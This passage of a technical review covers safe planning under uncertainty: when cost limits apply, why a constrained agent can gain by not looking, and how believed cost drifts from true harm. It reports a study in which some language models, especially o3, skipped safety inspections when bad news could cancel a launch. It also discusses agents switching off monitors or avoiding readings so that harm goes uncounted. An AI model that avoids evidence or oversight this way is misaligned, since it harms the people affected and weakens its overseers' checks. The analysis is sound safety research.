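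The violation rates also don't show how far a run went over the limit. On the smallest RockSample task, 51% of CGCP's runs exceeded the limit of 1, yet the average cost over all runs was only 0.51, so the excess on those runs must have been very small. In the tiger task, only listening has a cost, so "self-destruction" is too strong a term for a run in which the agent listened more than its budget allowed.

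Tunnels better illustrates what worries Ho and colleagues. The tunnel with the highest reward is rocky with probability 0.8, the next with probability 0.4, and the lowest-reward tunnel is always clear. CGCP took the riskiest tunnel 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there. ARCS never entered it, and chose between the other two based on its observations. The average cost fell from 1.01 with CGCP to 0.44 with ARCS, so the stricter constraint did prevent damage here, but the reward was 36% lower.

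The loss of reward was only 2% on RockSample with seven rocks, but almost 40% with four or eight. ARCS scales poorly, so slow search may explain part of the loss, but probably not much of it with four rocks. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit on that task to 1,000, too high to matter, ARCS matched CGCP and an unconstrained planner, at a reward of 16.9.

Replanning lowered CGCP's reward on five of the six tasks, and the small gain with eight rocks is well within the margin of error. With four rocks, replanning also increased the share of runs over the limit from 51% to 78%. CGCP with replanning still got a higher reward than ARCS on three tasks, though some runs went over the limit on each. These results therefore don't show that a limit at every belief always gives a higher reward than replanning.

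Later papers have built on the idea more than they have tested it. Stocco and colleagues, a separate group, suggest that their search method, which uses a multiplier for each history, could also be used to plan under Ho and colleagues' constraint, but they evaluate it only on standard constrained POMDPs. Gan and Mandal take a similar approach, but their contribution is mainly theoretical. Neither group repeats the benchmark or defends the standard model against the charge of self-destruction.

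### Who bears the harm

A constraint at the start is easiest to justify for a large fleet with one owner. Suppose a company runs the counterexample with 1,000 rovers. The expected damage is 5,000 whether they all bypass the tunnels or all take tunnel A, but the expected reward is 12,000 with tunnel A and 10,000 with the bypass. If all repairs come out of the same budget, stopping the rovers that read "rocky" makes the company worse off. The company also knew when it approved the plan that about half the rovers would drive on after an alarm, so it can't call any one of those cases a violation. The same reasoning applies to radio collisions.

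This defence is weaker when the harm falls on different people. A patient whose test shows that a treatment is dangerous gains nothing from the low risk to patients with better results. Gan and Mandal's example of a robot near people is similar, because the person in its path bears the risk it takes from that point on. The defence is also weak for a single expensive mission, since there are no other runs to balance a bad outcome.

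Some applications need both kinds of limit. Gan and Mandal describe online services with an error budget, an allowance for failures such as slow responses or downtime. An operator may freeze new releases once the budget is used up. The budget limits total failures, but Gan and Mandal argue that a service also shouldn't enter a congested state where the expected number of further failures is too high, even if the expected number was acceptable at the start.

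Written requirements for space missions can leave this question open. Rossi, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees*, attribute the odd behaviour of earlier constrained planners to a mismatch between operational requirements and the way the constraint is formulated. One of their sample objectives for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is to collect as many good samples as possible while keeping the probability of hardware failure below 0.00001. The objective doesn't specify when the limit has to hold. Mission engineers would probably not want a rover to accept certain failure after a discovery, but a limit that applies only at the start would allow it if the discovery had a probability of one in 200,000 and the rest of the plan was safe enough.

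A designer can choose the right constraint by asking the people who set the limit about particular discoveries. The limit should apply only at the start if they would still want the rover to enter tunnel A after a "rocky" report, and at every belief if they would call it back. They may also want a combination, such as an average cost of at most 5 and an expected cost of at most 10 after any report. That combination would let the rover always take tunnel A in the counterexample, but would never allow a cost of 302 after a rare discovery.

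Experiments could show what is lost under each choice, though not what people should value. On Tunnels, ARCS used less than half of the permitted average cost, which may partly explain its lower damage. A fairer test would lower CGCP's limit to 0.44 and check whether it still earns more than ARCS's 1.03. If it did, the difference would be the reward lost by applying the limit at every belief. The test should also record how far each run exceeds the limit, not just how many runs do. Ho and colleagues call for better measures of self-destruction and for test problems where it is more severe.

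## When a constrained agent gains by not looking

When a safety limit must hold at every belief, the actions an agent is allowed to take depend on what it knows. The agent can therefore sometimes keep a risky action available by not finding out how risky it is.

### A worked illustration

This example keeps the odds of rocks, cost of damage and sensor from Ho and colleagues' original cave, but uses hypothetical rewards of 12 in tunnel A and 10 in tunnel B. Before choosing a tunnel, the rover may take one free reading of tunnel A or leave the sensor off. The cost limit is 5 at every belief.

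With the sensor off, tunnel A has a belief cost of 5, which is within the limit, so the rover enters and earns 12. If the rover takes a reading, half the time it gets a "rocky" report, which raises tunnel A's belief cost to 8. That is over the limit, so the rover must use tunnel B and earns 10. The other half of the time it gets a "clear" report, which lowers the cost to 2, and it can enter tunnel A and earn 12. Its average reward with the sensor on is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11, compared with 12 with the sensor off.

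Without the reading, the rover hits rocks on half of all runs, for an average true cost of 5. With the reading, it hits them only when a "clear" report is wrong, which happens on 10% of runs, for an average true cost of 1. The limit thus leads the rover to skip the reading and accept 4 more units of expected damage for 1 more unit of reward, without ever breaking the limit.

The incentive reverses as the limit changes:

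| Limit at every belief | Reward without the reading | Reward with the reading | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 10 | 10 | either |
| from 2 up to 5 | 10 | 11 | take the reading |
| from 5 up to 8 | 12 | 11 | leave the sensor off |
| 8 or more | 12 | 12 | either |

When the cost limit is below 5, the rover may enter tunnel A only after a favorable observation, so it gains from looking. When the limit is from 5 up to 8, the rover may enter without looking, and an unfavorable observation can only stop it from entering. A small change in the limit can therefore have a large effect. Lowering it from 5 to 4.9 reduces the average true cost from 5 to 1.

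These boundaries assume that choosing at random doesn't help, as in Ho and colleagues' version of the constraint. In Gan and Mandal's version, which limits only the cost to come, the rover could enter tunnel A with some probability at each belief. Looking would then help the rover when the limit is at most about 3.6 and hurt it when the limit is between about 3.6 and 8.

A rover that gains from looking may still stop looking too soon. Suppose the limit is 2 and the rover can take as many readings as it likes, with independent errors. Its best policy is to keep reading until "clear" reports outnumber "rocky" ones by one, then enter at once, because another "rocky" report would put tunnel A off limits again. The rover eventually gets this lead if the tunnel is clear, and gets it with probability 0.25 if the tunnel is rocky. It enters on 62.5% of runs, compared with 50% after a single reading,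 and the average true cost rises from 1 to 1.25.

### Why a limit at the start has no such effect

When the constraint limits expected cost as measured at the start, free information can't lower the reward the agent can attain. For any policy that doesn't use the sensor, a second policy can take the reading, ignore it and otherwise act identically. Its expected reward and expected cost are the same, so it meets the limit whenever the original does. The best policy with the sensor is therefore at least as good as the best policy without it.

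With a limit of 3 at the start, the sensor raises the rover's reward. Without a reading, the rover can enter tunnel A with probability 0.6, for an average reward of 11.2. With a reading, its best policy earns 11.5 at the same expected cost of 3.

This argument fails when the limit applies at every belief, because the rover can't ignore the reading. Even if the rover acts the same way, the reading changes its belief, and the limit applies to the new belief.

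A limit at the start doesn't make the rover use the reading to prevent damage, though. With a limit of 5, it enters tunnel A whatever the sensor reports, and its average reward and damage are the same as those of the rover that has a limit at every belief and leaves its sensor off. The stricter constraint therefore prevents no damage here and only keeps the rover from learning when damage is likely.

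### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers came across this problem in the 1970s in chance-constrained programming, a method of planning in which certain conditions must hold with at least a stated probability. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces the method to scheduling heating-oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather made that impossible, so the planners required only that the policy hold almost always. They had first treated the weather as an opponent in a game, but a malevolent, all-knowing opponent seemed a poor model.

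Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, distinguished two kinds of constraint for multi-period plans. A total chance constraint uses the joint distribution of all the uncertain quantities, like a constraint imposed at the start. A conditional chance constraint uses the distribution given what the planner has observed in earlier periods, like a constraint imposed at every belief. They noted that a conditional constraint may be impossible to satisfy after some observations. Their model also lets the required probability vary with the observations.

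Decision analysts measure what information is worth by comparing the best attainable payoffs with and without it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the best average payoff from choosing after learning the true state, minus the best average payoff from choosing without learning it. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the same difference for data that only partly reveal the state. In an ordinary decision problem, neither value can be negative, and EVSI can't exceed EVPI.

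Blau published a counterexample in 1974, in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*. In a basic chance-constrained problem, he found that 0 > EVSI > EVPI, meaning that sample information was harmful and perfect information was more harmful.

The rover example can produce the same ordering. Suppose the limit is 5 at every belief, and a weak sensor detects only 20% of rocky tunnels but never gives a false alarm. The sensor raises an alarm on 10% of runs, and on those runs the rover has to take tunnel B. Without an alarm, the belief cost of tunnel A is about 4.4, so the rover may enter it.

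| Information before the choice | Average reward | Value of the information | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| weak sensor | 11.8 | −0.2 | 4 |
| perfect sensor | 11 | −1 | 0 |

The perfect sensor prevents all the damage, but it also lowers the reward the most.

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper separated the dilemma into two parts, the negative values and the reversed order, and complained that Blau had only sketched his broader claims about Bayesian and classical statistics. In 1985 Jagannathan added a utility function, which turned the constrained problem into one of maximising expected utility. Both the negative values and the reversed order then disappeared. LaValle answered in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*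 that this is a different problem, so the result doesn't refute Blau's example.

LaValle's point also holds for the rover. Suppose a penalty of 0.3 per unit of cost replaces the limit of 5. Without a reading, tunnel A is worth 12 − 0.3 × 5 = 10.5, so the rover enters it. After "clear", tunnel A is worth 11.4, so the rover still enters it. After "rocky", tunnel A is worth 9.6, so the rover chooses tunnel B, which is worth 10. These are the same choices it makes under the limit. But taking the reading is now worth 0.5 × 11.4 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.7, which is more than 10.5, so the rover uses the sensor. A penalty can therefore lead to the same tunnel choices as a limit but a different decision about whether to use the sensor.

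Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared chance-constrained programming with models that penalize corrective action, and called it seriously deficient as a modelling technique. That judgment is probably too broad, because the rover example shows that total constraints don't have this fault.

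### When more information cannot hurt

A theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953 explains why information is normally harmless. If the available actions stay the same whatever the agent learns, every agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well with a more informative signal, because it can ignore the extra information.

Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, studied what happens when the available actions depend on the signal. In one example, a manager who receives news about the firm's prospects is no longer allowed to trade its shares because of insider trading laws. The manager can't regain that right by ignoring the news.

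Information can hurt an agent even when it comes with more options. Sulganik and Zilcha give an example with two equally likely states. An uninformed agent receives one of two signals that are unrelated to the state. After signal 1, its only action succeeds only in state 2, and after signal 2, its only action succeeds only in state 1. The agent therefore succeeds half the time, and if each success has a payoff of 10, its average payoff is 5. In the informed case, each signal reveals the state with the same number, and the agent gets a second action after each signal that has no payoff in that state. It now has twice as many options but always gets 0, because the action that would succeed is available only after the other signal.

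Their theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases. Suppose signal system Q is a noisy version of signal system P. That is, Q takes each signal yₖ from P and replaces it with signal yⱼ with probability Rₖⱼ. Write B(P, yₖ) for the set of actions available after yₖ under P, and B(Q, yⱼ) for the set available after yⱼ under Q. Then P is at least as valuable as Q, for every utility function and every initial belief, if

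B(Q, yⱼ) ⊆ B(P, yₖ) whenever Rₖⱼ > 0

In words, any action that is available after a coarse signal must remain available after each finer signal that could have produced the coarse one. The better-informed agent can then copy the other agent by adding the noise to its own signal and picking the action the other would have picked, which is sure to be available. It may also find a better action.

For the rover, the coarse signal is no report, and the finer signals are "rocky" and "clear". With a limit of 5, both tunnels are available without a report, but only tunnel B is available after "rocky", so the condition fails. With a limit of 4, only tunnel B is available without a report, and it stays available after either report, so the condition holds. The condition fails only for limits from 5 up to 8, the range in which the rover leaves its sensor off.

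The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the reward for tunnel A were only 9, the rover would lose nothing when a "rocky" report ruled it out. In a larger problem, a reading that rules out one good action may improve other choices enough to outweigh the loss.

### Which constraints meet the condition

The theorem applies to a problem with many steps if we treat each complete plan as a single action. Almost-sure constraints meet its condition because an almost surely safe plan avoids failure from every state in the belief support, and a reading can only shrink that support. Any plan available before a reading therefore stays available after every possible result.

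Limits on expected cost at every belief don't generally meet the condition. The belief before a reading is the average of the beliefs that could follow it, weighted by how likely each reading is. The belief cost averages in the same way:

C(b, a) = Σₒ P(o) C(bₒ, a)

Here bₒ is the belief after reading o. For tunnel A, the equation is 5 = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2. Unless every reading leaves the expected cost unchanged, at least one raises it above the average. If the limit lies between the average and the highest expected cost after a reading, the action is available beforehand but not after some results. So whenever a reading can change an action's expected cost, the condition fails for some limits. The same is true of limits on the probability of failure, since that probability is the expected cost when failing has a cost of 1.

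The gap disappears when the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so an average cost of zero means the cost is zero after every reading.

### Two other reasons not to look

In the cave illustration, the cost function is correct and the rover's belief is accurate. The rover's incentive not to look comes entirely from the point at which the limit applies. An agent may also avoid observation for two other reasons, which call for different remedies.

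A constrained agent can gain by not looking when the designer counts only harm that someone detects, which is a form of observation cost. A rover that skips its wheel inspection then has a recorded cost of zero however many rocks it hits, so it satisfies all three kinds of constraint. Applying the limit only at the start instead of at every belief wouldn't help. The designer has to limit the true cost, which includes undetected harm. A related incentive to hide harm can arise when a human judge sees only part of the state.

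Research on monitored Markov decision processes addresses this problem for rewards. In these models, the environment produces a reward after every action, and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. Unseen rewards still count towards the agent's objective. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same. An agent therefore can't improve its true score by switching the monitor off, except by saving the cost of monitoring.

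The agent may still fail to look, because looking carries an immediate penalty and the benefit comes later. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they treat untried options as very good until observations show otherwise. Such an agent assigns the same high value to both coins, collects the nearer one, and never presses the button. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen addresses the opposite danger, in which an agent assumes too readily that what it learned under monitoring applies elsewhere, and adapts an algorithm to make the agent cautious where it can't observe rewards.

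The other reason is that looking may itself do harm. For example, the rover may have to drive over loose ground to take its reading. In the cave illustration, the reading prevents 4 units of expected damage, so leaving the sensor off is safer if taking the reading causes more than 4. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) treats such cases as a constrained problem, in which the agent explores as much as it can while keeping a required level of safety. Imposing the safety requirement exactly is NP-hard, so the method uses a stricter requirement that is easier to compute. This keeps the agent safe but may make it explore less than it could.

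### Evidence from agents, models and people

Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains an agent under a limit at every belief, gives it an optional sensor and measures how often it uses the sensor. The closest result is Ho and colleagues' counterexample, in which their planner bypassed the tunnels without a reading, although driving up and acting on the reading would have done less expected damage. But that plan also earned much less, and a rover that drove up could not decline the reading, so the result doesn't isolate the incentive not to look. A direct test would vary the limit and check whether use of the sensor falls at a limit of 5 and stops mattering at 8, as the calculation predicts.

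*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) provides indirect evidence from language models. Tafveez gave four models 900 deployment decisions in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. A model could inspect a safety report or other records first, or deploy immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned 0. When a named report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

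Some of this avoidance was reasonable given the points. If an undetected problem always causes a failure and a model always halts when it finds one, an inspection is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%, so skipping an inspection that deducts 60 points makes sense at 10% but not at 70%. Yet raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points for any model. Severity mattered far more. For o3, the rate rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones.

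A smaller experiment with 50 scenarios is closer to the rover's situation. Tafveez varied the price of inspecting and whether finding a problem would create a duty to fix it, which could delay or cancel the launch. The table shows how often each model inspected.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| free, duty to fix and possible cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
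| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The middle row resembles a limit at every belief, because bad news could rule out launching. Two of the four models inspected less in that condition, but only o3 inspected much less. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's inspection rate recovered to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 96%. The threat to the launch therefore seems to have discouraged them more than the duty to fix the problem did. When inspecting carried a 60-point penalty, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often, perhaps because it made inspection look like standard procedure.

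None of the models' explanations for skipping inspection mentioned a wish to stay ignorant. This is weak evidence about their reasons, because the classification scheme counted any explanation that compared payoffs as expected-value reasoning. Each test was also a single prompt that stated the option to inspect and its price, so the tests don't show whether a model would detect without prompting that it lacked evidence, or how an agent trained under a cost limit would behave.

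People often choose ignorance even when information is free. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced an experiment in which a participant chooses between $6 and $5 without knowing whether taking the $6 will leave another person with $1 or $5. One click reveals the answer. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the original participants didn't click, and that the share in 14 later studies ranged from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided such information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. The share who stay ignorant depends heavily on the default. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, it was 45% when participants had to click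 to learn the answer, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Vu and colleagues find support for the idea that people want an excuse that protects their self-image, though Grossman and Hua add that some may not be paying attention. The rover's incentive follows from the limit alone and doesn't require either explanation.

### Possible remedies

The designer could make the reading compulsory. The rover then earns 11 at an average true cost of 1. Switching the sensor on by default wouldn't be enough, because a planner that maximises reward would switch it off.

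When a robot can observe many different things, the designer also has to decide how much it should observe. *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) formalizes this with a planner that accepts a plan only if the total information it will gather is likely enough to exceed a set amount. Zhitnikov and Indelman designed it for robots that map their surroundings while working out their own position, not to stop agents from avoiding bad news.

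For the second purpose, the requirement would have to specify what the information is about. The rover's reading lowers its uncertainty about the rocks from 1 bit to about 0.72, a gain of about 0.28 bits. If the rule required that much information about anything, the rover could satisfy it by measuring the cave's temperature instead.

An agent that must take a reading can also be left with no admissible action, and Sulganik and Zilcha assign this case a value of minus infinity. The designer then needs a fallback, such as stopping, or a separate rule for unavoidable harm. Any limit that applies at every belief may need such a rule.

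Penalizing avoidable ignorance is less rigid. In the cave illustration, any penalty above 1 for leaving the sensor off would make the rover take the reading. But the penalty must exceed half the difference in reward between the tunnels, so the designer would have to adjust it whenever the rewards changed, as with a penalty for damage.

A rule could instead constrain the agent according to what it could have learned. The rover may then enter tunnel A without a reading only if it would still be allowed to enter after every possible result of the free reading. Since a "rocky" report would rule the tunnel out, a rover with its sensor off has to take tunnel B, and looking raises its reward from 10 to 11. This rule satisfies Sulganik and Zilcha's condition because it forbids the uninformed agent every action that a finer signal could rule out.

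The rule works for one reading, but it becomes extremely strict if the rover has unlimited free readings. A long enough run of "rocky" reports could always push the cost of tunnel A above 5, however many "clear" reports came before it. The rover could therefore never enter, just as under an almost-sure constraint. The designer would have to cap the number of readings that count as available.

Applying the limit only at the start removes the incentive to avoid free information, but it lets the agent knowingly do harm after a bad report. Adding a limit at every belief helps only if the limit at the start is tight enough. If the rover must meet a limit of 5 at every belief and a limit of 1 on its expected cost at the start, its best policy is to take the reading every time and enter tunnel A only after "clear", which earns a reward of 11.

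If the limit at the start is 3 instead, the best policy is to leave the sensor off and enter tunnel A on half the runs, and to take the reading on the rest. Its average reward is 11.5 and its average true cost is 3. A rover with only the limit at the start gets the same averages by always taking the reading and sometimes entering after a "rocky" report. Adding the limit at every belief therefore does not reduce the average harm, but makes the rover cause unknowingly some harm that it would otherwise have caused knowingly.

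## How far believed cost can differ from the harm done

A rover that leaves its sensor off does harm without knowing it, but its expected cost still includes that harm if it assigns the right probability to rocks being there. If the probability is wrong, an agent's expected cost can stay within the limit at every step while the agent does more harm than the limit allows.

### Equal on average, not on any one run

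Let hₜ be the history at step t and bₜ the correct belief given that history. The agent chooses its action from the history alone, so:

E[C(sₜ, aₜ) | hₜ, aₜ] = Σₛ bₜ(s) C(s, aₜ) = C(bₜ, aₜ)

E[C(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[C(bₜ, aₜ)]

The first line holds because a correct belief gives the true probability of each state after that history. The second line averages the first over all histories. Summing the discounted costs over all steps then shows that the expected totals are equal.

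Despite the proof, the two costs can differ on any single run. After a "clear" report, tunnel A has a belief cost of 2 and a true cost of either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 4. Over 100 such entries into separate caves, the average true cost will usually be between 1.2 and 2.8. But if 100 rovers enter the same tunnel because of one shared report, their average true cost is still either 0 or 10. Averaging over a large fleet brings the true cost close to the belief cost only if the rovers face independent hidden states.

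The proof also assumes that the agent holds the correct belief b. If it holds a different belief b̂, its error in the belief cost of action a is Σₛ (b(s) − b̂(s)) C(s, a). For tunnel A, this is 10 times the error in the probability of rocks. If a harm has a cost of 10,000, an error of 0.001 in its probability changes the belief cost by 10.

*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) distinguishes errors in the learned model, errors from representing the belief with samples, and errors in planning. The first two distort the belief. Truncated memory can also distort it, as in Zaccaria and colleagues' finite-window method.

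### A wrong sensor model

Suppose the rover's model sets its sensor's accuracy at 80%, but the true accuracy is 60%. After a "clear" report, the rover calculates a probability of rocks of 0.2, when the correct value is 0.4. The expected cost of tunnel A is therefore 4, not the 2 that the rover calculates. If the limit is 3 at every belief, the rover breaks it by taking tunnel A, even though its calculated cost is within the limit.

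Further readings make the belief cost less accurate relative to the true figure. The table assumes independent errors.

| "Clear" reports in a row | Cost the rover calculates | Correct expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

Both columns fall, but after five reports the correct cost is more than 100 times what the rover calculates. Correlated errors have a similar effect even when the rover assumes the right sensor accuracy. If dust on the lens causes the same mistake every time, five "clear" reports from an 80% sensor give no more information than one, and the expected cost stays at 2.

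In this example, the wrong accuracy has less effect on a limit applied at the start. With a limit of 3, the rover always enters after "clear" and half the time after "rocky", at a calculated cost of 3. The correct cost is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.5. The rover underestimates the danger after "clear" but overestimates it after "rocky", so the errors partly cancel. An almost-sure constraint isn't affected, because it forbids tunnel A at either accuracy.

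The sensor log may not show that a sensor is poor. With even odds of rocks, half of all first reports are "clear" whether the accuracy is 60% or 80%. Pairs of independent readings would agree 68% of the time at 80% accuracy and 52% at 60%, but correlated errors also raise agreement, which can make a poor sensor look accurate. The reliable check is to compare reports with the actual ground.

### A belief made of samples

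Planners for large problems usually store a belief as a finite set of possible states, called particles. Zhitnikov and Indelman, for example, approximate expectations by averaging over samples of the state. If a hazard has probability 0.001, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Lowering that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 samples.

Theorems about particle planning don't always cover this error. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) proves that planning with enough particles comes as close as desired to the best possible value. Its result for repeated planning assumes an exact Bayesian update after each real observation, so it doesn't apply to a robot that also carries its belief forward as particles.

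More computation helps, but the amount needed depends on the problem. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025) compares ways of estimating a belief in a simulation where the required safety probability is 0.95 and the researchers know the true unsafe areas. One of its sampling methods eventually converges to the exact belief, but this becomes harder as that belief grows more complex.

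### Why optimisation widens the gap

Suppose a route has a hazard with probability 0.001 and cost 5,000. The correct belief cost of the route is then 5, which exceeds the limit of 4. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is 0 if no sample contains the hazard, 5 if one does, and 10 if two do. The estimate is right on average, but the planner permits the route only when the estimate is 0, so it underestimates the cost every time it takes the route.

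Having more routes to choose from makes this worse. If there are ten such routes, each with its own hazard, the chance that at least one looks free of cost is about 99%. A planner looking for any route that appears to be within the limit will almost always find one, and the expected cost of that route is still 5. Even with 4,600 samples per route, a route passes if at most three of its samples contain the hazard. This happens about 33% of the time, so at least one of the ten routes still passes about 98% of the time. Overestimates don't compensate, because they only make the planner reject routes.

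The same effect occurs without any sampling when the rover's sensor model is wrong. If the rover always enters tunnel A, it correctly calculates an expected cost of 5. If it enters only after a "clear" reading, it calculates an expected cost of 1 at the start, but the correct figure is 2. Waiting for "clear" reduces the harm, but it also means the rover enters only when it underestimates the danger.

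A learned model gives an optimiser more errors to exploit. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied safety filters that rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of an action. In situations outside its training data, the network predicted that the robot would jump from the failure region to a safe state. A filter trained on such predictions underestimates the danger and may fail to prevent even familiar failures. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) acknowledges that its planner enforces safety in the learned model and not in the environment.

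### Beliefs learned from images

A robot with a camera usually relies on a neural network to compress its images into a latent state, a vector of numbers that serves as a belief, because it rarely has a list of states to assign probabilities to. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) built a constrained agent this way, called Safe SLAC, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. It learns a latent model that predicts images, rewards and costs. A second network, the safety critic, estimates future cost from the latent state, and a Lagrange multiplier weights that estimate.

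Earlier methods for agents that see the state adjusted the multiplier using the critic's estimates. When Hogewind and colleagues tried this, the critic was too biased for the agent to learn safe policies, and standard corrections didn't help. They therefore adjusted the multiplier using the real cost of each training episode, which the simulator supplies. This is direct evidence that believed cost can be too inaccurate to enforce a limit, although they don't report the size of the bias.

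With that change, Safe SLAC kept the average cost within the limit of 25 per episode on five of six simulated navigation tasks. On the sixth, with a four-legged robot, it slightly exceeded the limit. Tripling the rate at which the multiplier adjusts made that robot much safer but lowered its reward. In a task where a robot pushes a box that blocks its camera, the agent was safe but got little reward. The later *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) trains both its policy and its safety function on trajectories generated by a latent model, so errors in that model can affect both.

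*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) compared predicted and actual failures on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter trained only on ordinary camera images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had a thermal camera lifted it every time.

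Conventional accuracy scores understated this problem. A simple classifier labelled 87% of the wax images correctly with the ordinary camera and 97% with the thermal camera. But the ordinary images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, while the thermal ones removed about 80%.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Even a correct belief would have left some gap, because the bottle was empty in half of the training runs. But a model that can't distinguish full from empty should still give about a 50% probability to a movement that would spill a full bottle, well above 20%. A model with a touch sensor gave a probability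 below 20% to only one movement that caused a spill.

The latent state can also omit a relevant fact that the images contain. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a block that only the camera showed. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The world model's latent state was nearly identical within each pair, and a filter based on it couldn't tell the two scenes apart in any pair. When the world model was also trained on safety labels, the filter could tell them apart in only 10% of pairs. A separate network trained only for safety did so in 86%.

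### Hidden parameters that change the dynamics

The hidden fact may also be how the robot responds to its controls. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) changed gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia at the start of every simulated episode. Two kinds of robot had to perform four tasks, such as reaching a goal without hitting obstacles, with a cost limit of zero.

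The agent fits a weighted combination of learned functions to its recent movements and uses the weights as its estimate of the hidden parameters. A shield samples several candidate actions, predicts the next state for each, and checks whether the predicted distance to obstacles is still safe after subtracting a margin for prediction error. It chooses among the safest actions that pass, or takes the least bad one if none do. A separate change to training steers the agent away from actions with a high expected long-term cost.

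Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds its margin and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the test. They set δ to 2%. If no action passed on 5% of steps, the bound would be 6.9%, well above the limit of zero.

The combined method had violations on 0.5% to 2.65% of steps, depending on the task and the number of candidate actions. Averaged over the eight combinations of robot and task, the rate was between 1.56% and 1.73%, compared with 1.70% for the standard constrained method it was built on. The standard method had some advantage because it received the hidden parameters as input, but these averages still show little or no reduction in harm.

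With another base method and ten candidate actions, violations on one task fell from 13.4% of steps to 2.4%. But the change to training alone reduced them to 2.2%, so the shield probably contributed little there. Kwon and colleagues attribute the uneven results mainly to large prediction errors, which widen the margin and can also put the candidate actions in the wrong order. The shield also doesn't apply the margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects data.

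### Tail measures and sets of models

Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction α of a belief, gives some protection against a wrong belief. It equals the highest expected cost under any belief that gives each state at most 1/α times its original probability. After one "clear" report, the rover with the wrong sensor model gives rocks a probability of 0.2, but the correct probability is 0.4. With α = 0.5, its conditional value at risk is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 × 10 = 4, which equals the correct expected cost.

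After five "clear" reports, the correct probability is more than 100 times the stated one, but averaging over the worst half raises the calculated cost only from 0.01 to 0.02. The problem is worse when a hazard is missing from the samples, because its calculated cost is then zero and averaging over the worst half leaves it at zero.

Pariente and Indelman bound the error that sampling introduces into this measure. At a single step, the error is at most the range of possible costs times the largest gap between the true and sampled cumulative distributions of cost, divided by α. The bound holds only if that gap is smaller than α. With equally weighted, independent samples, a standard inequality guarantees a gap below 0.01 with 95% confidence at about 18,400 samples. A designer who cares about the worst 1% of the belief may therefore need far more samples than one who cares about the average.

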